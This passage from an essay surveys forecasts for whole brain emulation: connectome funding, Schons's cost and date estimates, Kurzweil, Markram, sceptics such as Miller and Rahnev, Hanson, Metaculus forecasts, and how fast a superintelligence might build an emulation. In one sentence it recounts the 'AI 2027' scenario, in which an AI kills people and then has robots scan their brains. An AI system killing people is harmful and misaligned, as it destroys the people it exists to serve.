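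The main public programme lags behind these hopes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023 with $150 million, aiming to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be able to scan a whole one by 2033. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the programme's grants as part of cuts at Harvard, as The Transmitter reported in *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. One affected project was to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues believe the technical work is continuing without NIH money.

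The programme has survived, and NIH has called for new proposals, due in July 2026 and February 2027. The Allen Institute in Seattle has a grant until August 2028 to image up to another 10 cubic millimetres, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* record. But the budget of the larger BRAIN Initiative, which funds the programme, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*. The 2028 target is still possible, but it now depends partly on whether the Harvard team can find other funding.

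### Recording a living brain

A finished mouse connectome would leave researchers roughly where worm researchers were in 1986, but with better information about the molecules at each synapse. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues call brain models "severely data-constrained". They most want researchers to record activity in a living brain and then map the connectome of the same brain, to learn how structure produces activity.

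The best example so far is a larval zebrafish, which is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons about once a second for two hours while the fish responded to different visual scenes. They then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the connectome to be ready in 2026.

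Nobody can yet record the activity of every neuron in a mouse brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, twice a second. Recording all 70 million at 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses as a benchmark, would produce 7,000 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect any foreseeable technology to make this possible. They propose learning to predict a neuron's activity from its shape, connections and molecules in fish and flies, where researchers can check the predictions, and then applying the method to larger brains. Schons calls this approach "speculative". The fly model's success with feeding and grooming is encouraging, but any date for a mouse or human emulation assumes that researchers will get the method to work.

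### Schons's dates

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish in three to eight years, or about 2029 to 2034, if somebody invests around $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. In May 2026 the Allen Institute also gave three to eight years for the fish and fly, and "a few decades" for the human. The two estimates are not independent, because the Allen Institute's comes from an article about the 2025 survey, which Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote.

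Schons describes his dates as optimistic, and his error bars run only towards later dates and higher costs. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer. The human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. He bases his fly and fish estimate on conversations with experts and on technological trends, and his mouse and human dates assume that this estimate is correct.

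These dates are also for a generic emulation, because researchers will probably have to combine data from many brains to get enough coverage. Schons gives no date for an individual emulation.

Schons's budget for a human emulation assumes that mapping will become even cheaper. He estimates that a human connectome would cost about 1,000 times as much as a mouse connectome, or roughly $100 billion for the first one. That is several times his budget for the whole emulation, which also has to cover the recordings, modelling and computer. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, a hundredth of the price his $100 million mouse project would achieve.

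## Kurzweil, the sceptics, Hanson, and whether AGI comes first

Schons's estimate of the late 2040s for a human emulation is well within the range that informed people have proposed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploading by the early 2040s, while some neuroscientists think it could take centuries. Both estimates could be wrong if AGI arrives first and does the research.

### Kurzweil and Markram

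Kurzweil is best known for predicting a "singularity" in 2045, which is separate from his date for uploading. The 2045 date comes from a calculation in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) about the world's total computing power, which doesn't involve scanning a brain. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. He also expects the world to be spending at least $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times that amount. Each year's new computers would then have a billion times the power of all human brains combined. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the singularity should happen at a billion times and not much earlier.

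His uploading dates are earlier. In the 2005 book he called the end of the 2030s a conservative estimate. According to Live Forever Club's notes on his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, the date is now the early 2040s, when he expects nanobots to enter a living person's brain and copy its memories.

Kurzweil's optimism starts with a low estimate of the brain's computing rate. In Edge's *The Singularity* he puts it at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, or 200 for each of 100 trillion connections. Sandberg and Bostrom's requirement is 50 times higher at the spiking network level and 500,000 times higher at the electrophysiology level. At the Roadmap's slow rate, those differences amount to about 11 and 36 years.

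The estimate is low because it covers less than a whole brain emulation. Kurzweil (2007), in *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, describes a "functional" emulation, which reproduces what each brain region does without simulating every neuron. He argues that a region such as the cerebellum is simpler to model than a single neuron, just as a pancreas is simpler to model than one of its cells. This might be a good way to build an AGI, and Kurzweil expects that by 2029 a computer will converse enough like a human to pass the Turing test. But a functional emulation wouldn't copy anybody's memories if the brain stores them in individual synapses.

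His price forecast was also far too optimistic. In the 2007 talk, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2029. At El Capitan's price, that much computing cost about $3.4 billion in 2024. Counting 16-bit arithmetic would make it about fifteen times cheaper, but still far more expensive than $1,000.

A research project doesn't need its computer to cost only $1,000, though. At El Capitan's price, 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS cost about $7 million, and El Capitan is 87 times faster than that. If Kurzweil is right about how much computation the brain needs, the obstacle is now a lack of knowledge about the brain rather than a lack of hardware.

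Kurzweil expected that knowledge to grow exponentially as well. According to AI Impacts, he wrote that scanning tools were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and that models followed closely behind the data. Complete connectomes have grown more slowly, doubling in size about every four years between the worm's in 1986 and the fly's in 2024. Models haven't followed closely behind the data, as the worm shows.

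The nanobots are a further problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, estimates that a human brain's wiring contains about 2 petabytes of information. To extract this from a living brain in a day, nanobots would have to transmit about 200 gigabits per second through the tissue. djbinder knows of no physical channel that could carry so much data without damaging the brain, and doubts that even a superintelligent AI would find one.

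Henry Markram made a bolder promise than Kurzweil and had more money to fulfil it. He led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates pieces of rodent brain in detail. At a TED conference in Oxford in 2009, he said that it was possible to build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union selected his Human Brain Project for ten years of funding, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In 2015 Blue Brain published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Markram's failure is a reason for caution about Schons's budgets, because it shows a large project can spend ten years on simulation and still lack the data it needs.

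### The case for centuries

In October 2015 Kenneth Miller, co-director of Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, wrote an essay for the New York Times, "Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?" Miller, who builds models of brain circuits, saw no reason why uploading would be impossible in principle, but he suggested that it might be "thousands or even millions of years" away.

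Miller thought that an emulation might need the molecular state of every synapse and dendrite, the branches on which neurons receive signals. Synapses and dendrites keep changing as the brain learns and keeps itself stable, so a connectome might show a connection's average strength but not its strength at a given moment. Hormones and chemicals released from the brainstem also change how whole circuits behave.

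Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist who studies perception, gave a shorter timeline in Georgia Tech's 2025 *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* He would be "shocked" if mind uploading worked within 100 years, but thinks it might in 200. He agrees with Miller that neurons constantly adjust, and says nobody knows whether a model can stop at the level of molecules. Researchers could leave out the irrelevant biology if they understood how the brain computes, but he thinks they are very far from that. The upload would also need extremely accurate simulated senses, since even small distortions could damage its mental health.

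Rahnev and Schons disagree less than their dates suggest. Rahnev thinks a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades, so most of his 100 years must be for turning the map into a working mind. His estimate is also for emulating a particular person, with memories and consciousness intact, whereas Schons's is for a generic emulation.

The sceptics' best argument is that nobody can measure a whole brain in fine detail as it changes. A synapse-level scan captures only one moment, but an emulation that runs for more than a few minutes needs rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and days.

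Small errors in those rules could matter a lot. djbinder, who is more optimistic than Miller about the technology's distant future, points out that antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all change learning or mood by acting on the brain's molecular machinery. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble the original person after years on a strange drug.

### The reply to Miller

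The Brain Preservation Foundation replied to Miller later that month in *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015). The Foundation evaluates methods for preserving brains after death, partly in the hope that somebody will emulate them, so it has a stake in the answer. Its president, Kenneth Hayworth, compared emulation to a moon shot that would take decades of heavily funded work.

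In its reply, the Foundation mainly argues that brains are noisy and highly redundant, so they are unlikely to depend on the position of individual molecules. If some molecular details do matter, a chemical fixative can lock them in place within minutes of death. The Foundation also denies that modellers treat a synapse as having "a single fixed strength", noting that Blue Brain's models already included hundreds of features of each neuron. It sees no reason why later models couldn't add hormones, brainstem chemicals and learning if these prove necessary.

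That last point is correct, but it does little to bring the date forward, because adding a variable to a model is easy compared with measuring its value in billions of neurons. The Foundation also cited the Human Brain Project as a reason for optimism, but that reason looks weaker now than it did in 2015.

The Foundation was more convincing when it asked what an emulation is for. Some people might accept losing part of their personality if they kept their memories. Its example is perineuronal nets, a mesh around some neurons that may stabilise synapses. If the nets affect how easily somebody learns but don't store what they have learned, an emulation could use average human nets. An upload that met this standard could arrive earlier than one that had to meet Miller's.

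Experiments could settle part of this dispute. The Foundation describes an "imitation game" proposed by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice, in which researchers would run the same experiment on living tissue and on a model of it, then see whether an expert could tell the results apart. They could find out which details matter by removing them from the model until it failed. A researcher told MIT's McGovern Institute that there is currently no scientific consensus on what counts as "good enough".

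A test of memory would be more relevant to individual emulations. Researchers could train some animals, preserve and scan their brains, and ask another team to work out from the scans alone what each animal had learned. Success would show that a dead brain's structure reveals at least some memories. Repeated failure with good scans would support Miller's view.

No experiment of this kind would show whether the work will take 40 years or 400. Miller's estimate of thousands of years, Rahnev's of two centuries and Hayworth's comparison with the Moon landing are all judgements about difficulty. The sceptics have good reasons to doubt that emulation will come early, but those reasons don't establish when it will come.

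### Why Hanson expected emulations first

Most forecasters now expect AGI to arrive before emulation. Robin Hanson argued that emulation would come first. When the Roadmap came out in 2008, he called emulation the most likely route to artificial intelligence. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy run by emulations, he expected them within about a century.

Hanson based that date on when three technologies would be ready: cheap parallel computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. He thought all three could plausibly be good enough in about a hundred years. As in the Roadmap, engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

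He estimated AGI differently, by asking AI researchers with at least 20 years in a subfield how far it had come towards human-level ability in 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. If emulation takes about 100 years, it would therefore come before AGI.

This calculation was fragile because Hanson had asked only a dozen or so people, and they were estimating progress as a percentage of an unknown total. He also assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. He didn't apply the same test to emulation. Worm researchers asked in 2016 about their previous 20 years might have given equally discouraging answers.

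AI has since advanced much faster than those researchers' answers implied. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Even if AGI arrives decades after that, it will come before Hanson's own date for emulation.

### What Metaculus users expect

In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. With 434 participants, this was one of the site's larger forecasts on the subject. The 1% assumes that at least one of the two technologies exists by 2060, because Metaculus will otherwise resolve the question as ambiguous. A year later, users gave a 0.5% chance on a simpler question, whether mind uploading will happen before AGI. Eth's estimate is several times higher, at 3%, although he considers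 himself pessimistic about emulation.

Forecasters also don't expect AGI to produce uploads quickly. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), 76 forecasters put the chance at 1% in November 2025. By October 2026, the estimate had risen to 4.5%, with 85 forecasters.

The site's median for emulating a human brain is 2073, about 43 years after its median for AGI. The gap is a rough measure, because different people answered the two questions and the AGI figure is a year newer. But if most forecasters thought AGI would make emulation possible within a decade, the emulation median should be around 2040. Instead it is about the same as the median in Sandberg's model, which leaves AGI out.

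Many users may have made their emulation forecasts when AGI seemed further away and never updated them. Or they may think uploading is unusually hard, even for an AGI. The November 2025 page supports the second explanation. It shows will_aldred's question beside one about radical life extension, and users gave a 65% chance that such treatments would be widely available within five years of AGI, so they evidently expect AGI to speed up biology a great deal. They put the chance of human extinction within those five years at only 1%, so fear that nobody will be left to upload can't explain the low number.

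The crowd does allow for a faster route through AGI. If AGI arrives in 2030, the combined forecasts imply about a 5% chance of uploading by 2035 and a 25% chance of emulation by 2042. Progress then apparently slows, and the chance of emulation takes another three decades to reach 50%. The only plausible explanation seems to be that the forecast combines the views of people who expect AGI to help enormously and people who don't.

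### How quickly AGI could do it

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that become superintelligent within a few years. In one of its two endings, robots scan the brains of the people the AI has killed and store the copies in 2030, roughly two years after superintelligence. The scenario mentions this only in passing and doesn't offer a worked-out forecast for emulation. Storing a scan is also much easier than running one.

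djbinder worked through the steps and concluded that emulation would probably take at least about a year, even with superintelligent AI. Such an AI could automate the proofreading and design better experiments, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue.

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons work and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
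| Test the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | At least one mouse brain to scan, emulate and check against behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order. Their times total 7 to 20 months, and djbinder gives about 6 months as the very optimistic limit. A cautious project might also emulate a monkey first.

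With the expansion microscopy setup that Tavakoli and colleagues used, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. djbinder assumes that faster optics could cut this to 16,000 years, although those optics don't yet have the necessary resolution. Finishing in a year would then require 16,000 microscopes, with $1 billion to $2 billion of components, and finishing in three months would require 64,000. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. djbinder estimates that the equipment for the fastest schedule would cost around $10 billion. That is small by the standards of AI companies, but somebody would have to build the factories while the neuron experiments were still running.

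Learning the rules is the least certain step. Each measurement destroys the neuron, so researchers need a new neuron for every condition and every point in time. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. djbinder doesn't know how many are necessary. A superintelligent AI could replace some of them with molecular simulations, but a simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

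Schons is more doubtful that AI would shorten the schedule. He expects it to speed up some parts of the work extraordinarily, but says there are dozens of interdependent steps, and a fast step doesn't help much if the next one is slow. Much of the necessary skill also comes from years of hands-on laboratory training. Researchers might also discover that a good model needs hundreds of molecular labels per neuron. By djbinder's figures, microscopists can image four to six labels at a time, so 200 labels would take about 40 rounds of staining and imaging, with a corresponding increase in time and cost.

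The one-year and several-decade estimates disagree less than they appear to. djbinder largely accepts Schons's dates for a world without AGI. Schons considers AI as a tool for human laboratories, while djbinder's one-year figure assumes superintelligence, unlimited automation and few failed experiments. AGI that only matches humans would not meet the first condition. On Metaculus, the median forecast puts superintelligence 28 months after the first weakly general AI. The one-year figure is therefore best treated as a minimum, counted from the arrival of superintelligence rather than AGI.

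Even if an AI could build an emulation, people might not ask for one soon. djbinder estimates a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 processors and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. An AGI could do the same intellectual work much more cheaply, so the economic motive Hanson had in mind would mostly disappear. The remaining customers would be scientists and people who want to live forever. Rahnev thinks enough billionaires want to live forever to pay for the research.

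Emulation could still come before AGI if governments halted AI development for long enough, or if investors spent as much on emulation as they now spend on AI. djbinder considers both unlikely. Modest spending before AGI would hardly change how soon emulation follows it, because an advanced AI would quickly redo most of the work. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million in advance would bring the first emulation forward by about a week.
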